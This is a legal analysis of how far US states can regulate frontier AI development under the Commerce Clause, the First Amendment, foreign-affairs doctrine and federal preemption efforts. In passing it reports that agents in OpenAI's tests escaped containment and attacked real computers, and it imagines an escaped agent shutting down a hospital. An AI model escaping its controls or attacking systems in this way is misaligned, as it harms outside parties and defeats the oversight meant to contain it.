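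An injunction also binds only the parties to the case. An order against OpenAI would leave Google free to continue testing its agents, though Google would certainly take notice. A statute covers every developer that meets its definition, and it can apply before anything has gone wrong. Bonta could sue over testing because agents had attacked real computers. He would have much less evidence to show a judge if a company were rapidly automating its AI research but nothing had escaped.

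Litigation can also discourage openness. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents is now evidence against it, and other companies may conclude that they should keep fewer records or volunteer less. A reporting law such as AB 1 would reduce this problem by making disclosure compulsory for all of them. But a lawsuit also gives the state a way to get information it has so far failed to obtain. Once a case is under way, a judge can order the company to hand over documents and its employees to answer questions under oath.

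General state law is also harder for the federal government to override. Several federal proposals to override state AI laws, including the White House framework of March 2026, would leave it in place. Under such a proposal, Bonta's suit could continue even if Congress suspended SB 53. But a federal rule can still displace general law by implication, as in the airbag case *Geier*. If Congress deliberately let developers choose how to contain their tests, OpenAI could argue that a state judge cannot take that choice away.

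## What the Constitution lets states require of AI developers

Congress has not displaced state rules on AI development, so any limit on states' power to make them must come from the Constitution itself. Critics of state regulation point to interstate trade, free speech, and federal control of foreign affairs and national security. No court has yet applied any of these limits to a binding safety rule on how a company trains a frontier model. The most relevant cases are Supreme Court decisions about state laws on pork, insurance and nuclear power, and a pending appeal over a California disclosure law.

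### Interstate trade after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this an unwritten limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, divide the doctrine into three rules. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own, regulate conduct outside its borders, or burden interstate trade excessively relative to a law's local benefits.

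The ban on discrimination is the core of the doctrine. In the 1930s New York barred the sale of out-of-state milk unless the dealer had paid the farmer the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own farmers. Like a tariff, the law canceled the advantage of out-of-state farmers with lower costs, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce it.

Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats everyone alike stands unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. To comply, the grower would have had to build a $200,000 plant it did not need.

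The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it much harder to challenge state laws that do not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The pork producers who sued conceded that the law treated California farmers the same way, but argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls farming elsewhere.

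All nine justices rejected the idea that effects outside a state make its law almost automatically invalid. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that "many (maybe most) state laws" influence behavior elsewhere. A narrower limit survived from *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices refused to enforce an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it. California's pork law differed because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

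The justices divided over *Pike*:

| Justices | Can a court weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on trade? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the challenge |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the challenge |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the challenge |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court reconsider |

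Six justices thought a court could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits, and five thought the alleged burden was substantial, but the pork producers still lost. Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote because she did not think a judge could compare dollars with California voters' moral objection to cruelty. The benefits of an AI safety rule would be deaths and damage avoided, which are easier to compare with a company's costs, so a court might be more willing to weigh them. The developer would then have to show that its costs clearly exceed the value of preventing a catastrophe, which is among the weightiest interests a state can have.

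Critics of state regulation acknowledge that *Ross* hurt their case. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which worries about states imposing their preferences on the national economy, described the decision as part of a significant judicial retreat. a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, based on a panel of appellate lawyers, concedes that the doctrine "leaves significant room for states to regulate". In a Cato Institute paper, *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier proposes a separate test, which suggests he may doubt that challenges would succeed under the existing ones. Under his test, drawn from older cases on railroads, milk and trucking, courts would strike down state laws that structurally obstruct interstate commerce.

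### A research cap on a California company

Suppose California adopted a cap like the one in SB 27, barring developers from devoting more than 50% of their computing to research and development. The cap's legality would depend heavily on where the developer works.

The first case is a company whose offices, researchers and chips are all in California. The cap does not discriminate against outsiders, since it binds a local business, and it does not regulate conduct outside the state. Customers in Ohio might wait longer for a better model, but states have always regulated factories that ship their goods across the country.

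Under *Pike*, the company would stress the burden on those customers and on the national industry. It would also argue that a lighter rule, such as required testing, could protect people, because a court may consider whether a less burdensome law would serve the same interest. California could answer that the danger is the industry's overall pace, which testing one model at a time does not slow. It could also cite *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), which held that the clause does not protect a company's preferred "methods of operation". Much of the burden would fall on California's employers and taxpayers, so legislators would have strong reasons not to set the cap carelessly. The cap would probably survive, though the courts have never reviewed a state law designed to slow a national industry.

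The case becomes harder if the California company rents its chips in another state. Its employees still decide in California what those chips will run, and California can regulate what they do within its borders. But the computing that the cap measures would happen elsewhere.

### The same cap on a Texas company

A hypothetical developer does all its research and training in Texas, and its only activity in California is selling access to its models. Like the developer in the earlier example, it uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research, and it earns 12% of its revenue from Californians.

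The cap still does not discriminate on its face, but California's reasons for extending it to Texas could matter. If legislators said they wanted to stop Texas developers from overtaking local ones, the law would look like New York's milk rule, which took away an advantage outsiders had. It would look more like an ordinary safety law if they said a model built too quickly in Texas could harm people in California.

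The rule on outside conduct is a bigger problem. An order on how the company uses its computers in Texas would directly regulate conduct in Texas. California could instead ban the sale in the state of any model whose developer exceeds the cap, which would look more like the pork law. But the pork law applied only to pork sold in California, so a farmer could keep some pigs in larger pens for that market and raise the rest as before. The cap covers all of a developer's computing, including research on models that no Californian will use. A sales ban based on it would be closer to a ban on pork from any farmer who keeps even one pig in a small stall, and the law upheld in *Ross* did not go that far.

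The difference also affects the *Pike* test. Gorsuch, writing for four justices, noted that pork producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California, or leave the California market. The Texas developer cannot separate anything, because the cap applies to its total. It must cut research from 60 units to 50 worldwide or give up 12% of its revenue. A judge could find that choice much harsher than the one the pork producers faced.

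Frazier makes the general version of this argument in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He writes that new pig pens are affordable, but training one frontier model for California and another for everyone else is "a billion dollar undertaking". He is right that a company cannot divide a training run by state, but many rules do not require separate models. If California and New York both require a test for help with biological weapons, the developer can run one test that satisfies both. A developer can even comply with different caps on research by staying under the strictest one.

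State laws are more open to constitutional challenge when they contradict each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudguards partly because a truck arriving from a state with a different standard would have needed two to four hours of work at the border. AI developers could cite that precedent if one state required what another prohibited. The current state laws on frontier AI closely resemble each other and do not conflict in this way.

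Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that technology has weakened the case against state rules. In the 1990s, website operators could not tell where their visitors lived, so one state's law could determine what everyone saw. Now companies can adjust a service by location, as xAI did when it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. This reasoning works well for a product's features, but it does not answer Frazier's argument about training, because nobody can adjust a finished training run for one state's users.

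Some developers also have little ability to withdraw from a state, the option Gorsuch relied on. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a company that publishes its model for anyone to download could face liability in New York even if its license forbids use there.

Lower courts still enforce the limit on regulating conduct outside a state. Perault and Ramaswamy report that in 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the price of insulin in sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state if a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug. Price laws are the kind most like those the Supreme Court had struck down before. A safety law is different, but a California cap on computing done in Texas has the same weakness, since it governs what parties outside California do, whether with each other or alone.

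California would do better to regulate the models offered in the state. It could forbid anyone to offer a frontier model to Californians unless the developer had tested it for specified dangers at set points during training. Like the farming in *Ross*, the testing would take place outside California, in this case in Texas, but the requirement would apply only to models sold in California. A developer that broke the rule would lose the right to sell that model there but could keep training it.

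California can also act when conduct elsewhere causes harm in California. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ross* that a state may prosecute people for acts outside its borders only if those acts were intended to harm someone in the state and did so. The limits on civil suits are looser. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, in the Texas Law Review, explains that the Due Process Clause bars punitive damages for a defendant's lawful activities in other states but puts only minimal limits on other civil liability for them. If an AI agent escaped from the Texas lab and shut down a hospital in Fresno, California could probably sue the developer even if every engineer involved was in Texas.

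Congress could remove the dormant Commerce Clause problem, because the doctrine applies only when Congress has not approved the state law. Federal law has let states regulate insurance on this basis since 1945. State power over a developer in Texas may therefore depend on Congress's permission, but Congress would not have to write any safety rules itself.

### xAI's suit over training data

States have kept to disclosure requirements partly because they seem legally safe. They are safe under the dormant Commerce Clause, since publishing a document costs little and one document can serve every state. But a law that makes a company publish something compels speech, and the First Amendment protects companies from some compelled speech.

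*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), a LawAI commentary, sets out three tests that courts use. The default is strict scrutiny, which laws seldom survive and which also threatens Minnesota's nudification ban. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about an electric utility's advertising, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The easiest test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest, unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome.

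The main issue in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law on training data that took effect on January 1, 2026, is which test applies. The law requires a company that offers generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data it used to develop the system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to models released since 2022.

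xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which were quite general. If California accepts summaries like those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

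On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training disclosure law, while xAI's case against it proceeds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the disclosures it requires help customers choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence the views of xAI's models, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this.

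Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, a test easier for the state to meet, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside the regulation of misleading advertising. California still won under the harder test, but Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the parties produce more evidence, such as evidence that consumers gain little from these summaries.

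xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Attorney General Bonta replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The judges heard argument on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

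A narrow ruling for xAI might affect only AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny could also endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AB 2013, thinks xAI will probably lose, but he compares the case to an existential risk because a loss for California would do so much damage.

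### Facts, opinions and safety reports

SB 53 is more open to constitutional challenge than AB 2013 in one respect. It requires a developer to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk, which is an opinion about its own product, whereas AB 2013 requires disclosure of facts, such as whether a dataset contains copyrighted books.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law of this kind, which required online services to report on risks their products pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that the court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" of exposing children to harmful content. The reports went to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so a state cannot assume that confidentiality protects a reporting requirement from challenge. Judges have also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and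 glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger, as they do about catastrophic risk from AI.

California has good replies. The children's law made companies judge which content is harmful, which came close to making them censor other people's speech. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen raises no such concern. The cancer cases involved warnings written by the state, while a developer covered by SB 53 writes its own assessment and is free to conclude that the risk is low. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's law on social media moderation reports but suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies, which is largely what a safety framework is.

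Incident reporting requirements should be easier to defend, since whether an agent escaped a test is usually a matter of fact. A law that made developers publish a warning that their product might cause mass deaths would be much harder to defend, because many developers would disagree with the warning and the state would be forcing them to say it anyway.

Congress would face the same limits. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite a House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the Federal Trade Commission set its own disclosure rules for training data. If the Ninth Circuit reads the First Amendment as xAI wants, those rules would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

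### Whether training a model is speech

A duty to run a test or suspend training regulates what a company does, so it avoids the problem of compelled disclosure. But developers also argue that a model is itself expressive, so a state that changes how they build it is changing what they say.

xAI made this argument in its challenge to a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. It claimed that it would have to obey by "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* explains that the company relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. If arranging other people's posts is speech,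 training a chatbot to answer in a certain way may be speech too.

The argument is strong against a law that dictates a model's views, such as one requiring it to praise the governor, but weaker against other laws. Justice Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that a platform's decisions might lose protection if its owners leave them to an AI, because no person may have made an expressive choice. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output was speech. Courts have protected computer code as speech since the 1990s, but they have also let governments regulate what code does when someone runs it.

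A cap on research computing would apply to a developer regardless of what its models output. Courts usually review such a rule under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, a rule may incidentally restrict expression if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more than that interest requires. Preventing an AI system from escaping control is unrelated to suppressing expression, and a duty to test a model before using it internally restricts expression very little.

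Under the First Amendment, a state could find it easier to stop a training run than to make the developer publish an essay about the run's dangers. The dormant Commerce Clause makes a report easier to require than a halt, at least for companies in other states, because a halt costs them much more.

The legality of an order would depend partly on the state's reason for it. If California suspended a model because its agents were attacking other companies' servers, the order would target conduct. But if the state blocked a release because the model explained how to make nerve gas, the developer could call the order a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts treat with great suspicion. The state might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to punish people for giving expert advice to terrorist groups.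 However, the Court deferred to Congress and the executive on national security in that case, and a state could not count on the same deference.

### Foreign affairs and national security

Frazier also argues that AI has made biological weapons easier to build, and that under the Constitution such threats place frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority. The Constitution does reserve some matters for the federal government, such as making treaties and, unless a state is invaded or in imminent danger, waging war. But it does not forbid states to protect their residents from a danger merely because the danger is also national. California, for example, has its own criminal law against weapons of mass destruction.

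Two Supreme Court decisions show when a state law interferes too much with foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying goods or services from companies that did business with Burma, because of the military government's abuses. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions and gave the president flexible control over them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court held that the federal statute preempted the state law because the state law reduced the president's bargaining power. *Crosby* was an ordinary preemption case, so it doesn't help a developer challenge SB 27, because there is no federal statute for SB 27 to obstruct.

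*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further. California had required insurers operating in the state to disclose the policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on them. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a compensation fund. No act of Congress forbade the California law, and the agreement did not expressly override it. The Court still struck down the law, 5–4, because it undercut the president's method of settling the claims.

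So a state law can be invalid even without a conflicting federal statute. But *Garamendi* involved agreements with foreign governments, on a subject that presidents had long settled through such agreements. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described its claims-settlement cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances and refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas criminal procedure. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it held that executive statements of policy without the force of law could not invalidate a California tax on multinational companies. Likewise, a White House policy of winning the AI race with China would not by itself displace a state duty to test models, though a binding agreement with China on the pace of AI development might displace a state law that set a different limit.

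The Supreme Court has only once clearly struck down a state law for intruding on foreign affairs when the law conflicted with no federal policy. That case, *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), concerned an Oregon inheritance law that led judges to criticize communist governments from the bench. The Supreme Court has hardly used the case since, but the Ninth Circuit relied on it in 2012 to strike down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. It found that the state's real aim was to take a position on foreign policy.

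A general safety rule does not take such a position. A state rule that restricted developers because they work with Chinese researchers would come much closer to doing so. SB 27 falls between the two. Its purpose is safety, but opponents could argue that slowing the country's five fastest-moving labs would have more than an incidental effect on U.S. rivalry with China. That argument would apply an old and rarely used precedent in a new way, and it would probably fail unless the federal government could point to a specific policy with legal force.

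### How Washington came to control nuclear safety

Nuclear power is the best example of a dangerous technology that the federal government regulates almost alone, and that control came from legislation. In 1946 Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly. In 1954 it let private companies build reactors under federal licenses but kept radiation safety under federal control.

In 1976, California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. The state's stated reason was economic: a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down and leave customers to cover the cost. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), usually called *PG&E*, the Supreme Court accepted that reason and upheld the moratorium, declining to search for the legislators' true motive.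 If California had acted out of concern for radiation safety, the Court explained, the law would have been invalid because Congress had taken over that field.

The justices reached this answer by reading the Atomic Energy Act and its history, not by reasoning that nuclear technology was too dangerous or too important to the military for states to have any say. If danger and military value alone excluded the states, the Court could have decided *PG&E* without asking what Congress had done. Congress has passed no comparable act for AI.

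States kept considerable power even where Congress had taken control of nuclear safety. A year after *PG&E*, the Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* that federal nuclear law did not prevent a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination. If Congress takes over AI safety in similar terms, states might still refuse new data centers because of their effect on electricity bills, and juries might still punish a reckless developer.

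### Firm, doubtful and weak ground

The ratings below are predictions that assume Congress passes no law on the subject. The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's appeal could change the ratings for disclosure.

| State rule | Developer that works in California | Developer that trains in Texas and sells in California | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish facts, such as data sources or incidents | Fairly firm | Fairly firm | First Amendment |
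| Publish a risk assessment | Doubtful, but defensible | Doubtful, but defensible | First Amendment |
| Test each model, or let an outsider check the tests | Firm | Fairly firm if the duty covers only models offered in California | Regulating outside conduct |
| Suspend a model during an emergency | Firm if the reason is dangerous conduct | Firm for sales in California, weak for training in Texas | Regulating outside conduct |
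| Cap the share of computing used for research | Fairly firm, but untested | Weak | Regulating outside conduct; *Pike* |
| Dictate the opinions a model expresses | Weak | Weak | First Amendment |
| Protect local developers from outside competition | Weak | Weak | Discrimination |

This evidence contradicts the strong form of premise 2. States can require more than disclosure, and a duty to test may be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about risk. The critics' best constitutional argument applies to a state that tries to control how a laboratory in another state operates.

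That argument gives some states more power than others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so California can regulate much of their research as conduct within the state. Ohio has no comparable cluster of frontier developers. It could set conditions on the models that companies sell to Ohioans, but it would have little constitutional basis for deciding how fast those companies build new ones.

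## Attempts to block state rules without replacing them

The Constitution leaves California free to regulate much of the frontier industry, so removing that power would take a federal law. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to pass one several times since 2025, without proposing federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Congress has refused so far, though pressure from the White House has probably stopped some state bills.

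### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September. If the House bill had become law, California could not have enforced most of SB 53 until 2035.

In the Senate, Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, opposed the change. The bill added $500 million to BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that pays for internet connections in places without good service. She warned that the federal agency running BEAD could also cancel grants it had already promised and reissue them with the condition attached. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the provision, disputed this.

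On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a defeat described in Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the provision had clearly lost.

Supporters tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress left it out despite heavy lobbying by Trump and the technology industry, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Opponents included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who called the idea "AI Amnesty", and some Republican governors who saw the White House's approach as a giveaway to AI companies.

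### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directs federal officials to use their existing powers against state laws and to ask Congress for more powers, but it does not itself invalidate any state law.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. She created it on January 9, 2026, in a Justice Department staff memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force can sue a state or join someone else's suit, but it cannot suspend a law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says that companies' obligations stay the same until a court grants an injunction. The order does not require the Commerce Department to refer a state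 law to the task force first, although the law firm thought it would have to. The Justice Department did not wait for a referral in its first case.

That case concerned Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting people differently by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

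The department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out. The order lists interstate commerce as its first legal ground, and that ground matters most for AI development. An equal protection argument would be useless against a duty to test models for dangerous abilities. The department may have left out interstate commerce for a procedural reason, because a federal civil rights statute gives it a special right to join equal protection cases.

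Colorado legislators had significantly narrowed the law by early July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). They had been trying to amend it before xAI sued, so the federal intervention may have added to the pressure without causing the change.

In August the department also filed a statement in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, but it did not ask the judge to block the law. Neither case involves the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

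The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, which coordinates the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### A missing list and $21 billion

The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. It required the evaluation to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. Commerce could argue that SB 53 belongs in the second group because it requires transparency reports.

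Listing would not invalidate a state law, but it could cost the state money and lead to other federal action. Commerce missed its March 11 deadline, and Jenner & Block noted after the Colorado intervention that the list was still unpublished.

"To the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", the order bars states with a listed law from receiving the BEAD money left over after states have paid for their planned broadband construction. BEAD's leftover money totals about $21 billion, roughly half the program's budget. Other agencies must consider making their discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money.

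Funding conditions are the order's most practical threat, because the federal government can withhold money without first winning a lawsuit. But federal agencies generally cannot add grant conditions that Congress has not authorized, and the Supreme Court requires Congress to state such conditions clearly. A state that lost its share of BEAD money could point out that the Senate considered tying that money to AI laws in 2025 and voted the proposal down. Courts give limited weight to failed proposals, so this would help the state's case but not decide it.

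No state had to bring that case in the first nine months after the order, because the government had not said which states would lose money. In September 2026 the agency that runs BEAD, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), assigned some of the leftover funds to homes and businesses that still lack service. It postponed guidance on other uses until it knows how much serving those locations will cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that the agency allows up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review. If every step takes that long, the process will end around June 2027.

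The later guidance will also have to identify which states are ineligible because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting on September 30 while senators pressed NTIA for answers. The delay leaves legislators guessing about what funding their state could lose by passing an AI law, which may deter some of them more than a clear rule would.

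### Preemption by federal agencies

The order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the most directly aimed at laws like SB 53 and the only one that could replace them with a federal rule, though that rule would cover disclosure rather than safety. The FCC has 90 days to begin after Commerce publishes its list.

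The FCC would need authority from Congress over a subject to issue a regulation that preempts state law on it. Its main statute deals with communication by wire and radio, so the FCC would have to persuade a court that a law written for telephones and broadcasting lets it decide what an AI developer must report about a model's ability to help make a pathogen.

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the narrower task of explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. In July, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a model's outputs for ideological ends without telling them. It contends that a state law that pushes companies to do this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts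 with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example is Colorado's AI law, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes as "since-revised".

The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The FTC does not need an express statement from Congress, since preemption can be implied. But a policy statement only explains how an agency understands the law, and a judge can disagree. The theory would also do little to free companies from rules on AI development, because a developer can let an outside evaluator inspect its tests, or keep an agent off the internet, without making its model say anything false.

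### The framework of March 2026

Finally, the order asked White House advisers to draft recommendations for a federal statute. The White House released them on March 20, 2026, as a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. They have no effect on state law unless Congress enacts them, because they are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

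The framework, as reproduced by StratML, would bar states from regulating AI development on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. It would also bar states from penalizing developers for someone else's unlawful use of their models, or unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without AI.

States would keep their general laws, including those against fraud and those that protect children and consumers. They would also keep control of zoning and of how their own agencies buy and use AI. The White House opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

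The framework is a set of recommendations without statutory definitions, so the following results are predictions.

| State measure | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1's embedded evaluators and orders to suspend training | Barred | AI development |
| SB 27's limit on research computing | Barred | AI development |
| SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework | Barred at least for testing and internal use | AI development |
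| Safety rules for children's use of chatbots | Mostly kept | Child protection |
| Refusing permission for a data center | Kept | Zoning |
| Buying AI only from developers that pass an outside audit | Probably kept | State procurement |
| California's lawsuit over OpenAI's tests | Probably kept | General law |

Even under this framework, a large state would have some influence over development through what it buys. California, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not let outsiders test it before internal use. This would be much weaker than a legal duty, because a developer could avoid the condition by giving up the state's business. A company could also argue that the state was using its purchases to regulate development indirectly.

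The lawsuit is the hardest case. If Attorney General Rob Bonta won an order on how OpenAI runs its tests, he would defend it as an ordinary remedy under general law, and OpenAI would argue that it was a state rule on AI development. Congress would need much more precise language than the framework's to settle that dispute.

### Does asking for a ban concede that states have the power?

If states already lacked power over AI development, Congress would have little reason to take it away, because the Justice Department could ask a court to strike down SB 53 under the Constitution as it stands. Even Trump's order asserts only that state laws "sometimes" regulate unlawfully beyond state borders, which implies that some do not. It also calls for a national framework that "must forbid" conflicting state laws.

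The White House's description of AI development as "inherently interstate" is a good reason to think Congress may regulate it, which nobody seriously disputes, but does not by itself prevent states from regulating it too. Farming and insurance are also interstate businesses, and states regulate both. The phrase resembles an old Supreme Court test, from *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852), under which some subjects need a single national rule and only Congress may regulate them. The Court now relies mainly on the tests it discussed in the pork case.

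Supporters of preemption can reply that a statute would help even those who expect to win in court. A constitutional challenge can take years and usually decides only one state's law. Congress could settle the question for all fifty states at once, and a developer would know well before 2028 whether it had to hire an Illinois auditor. There is real legal doubt about some rules, such as a California cap on computing in Texas. Congress also sometimes writes into a statute what its members believe the Constitution already requires.

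The White House could reasonably want a statute to settle doubt about state power, whatever its lawyers think. Its request for a ban is therefore not an admission that states have the power. But if it wants a statute for this reason, it has to accept that there is doubt, and doubt is not enough to support premise 2, which holds that states cannot go further. A statute would also start new litigation over where "AI development" ends and general law begins.

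The government's choices in court are slightly better evidence of what its lawyers think. They have had instructions since December 2025 to challenge state laws for interfering with interstate commerce, but left that argument out of their Colorado complaint. They may be saving it for a stricter law, such as AB 1, where they would have a better chance of winning.

### State bills that failed under federal pressure

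The clearest case of federal pressure stopping a state bill is from Utah, a Republican state. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On February 12, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

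Fiefia told NPR that the White House never explained what this meant (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). During the debate, he said that a teenager had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. The House majority leader, also a Republican, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.

HB 286 was mainly a disclosure bill. The order rules out preempting child safety laws only in the legislation that the White House recommends to Congress. This exception does not stop officials from opposing a state bill or the task force from challenging a state law.

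In Florida, an AI bill of rights stalled after the administration reportedly opposed it, although Republican Governor Ron DeSantis had made it a priority, according to Pluribus News. Both cases fit the third meaning of "cannot", a lack of will. No federal statute prevented Utah's House from voting on HB 286 the day after the memo arrived. Its members depended on Washington only in that they did not want to defy a president of their own party.

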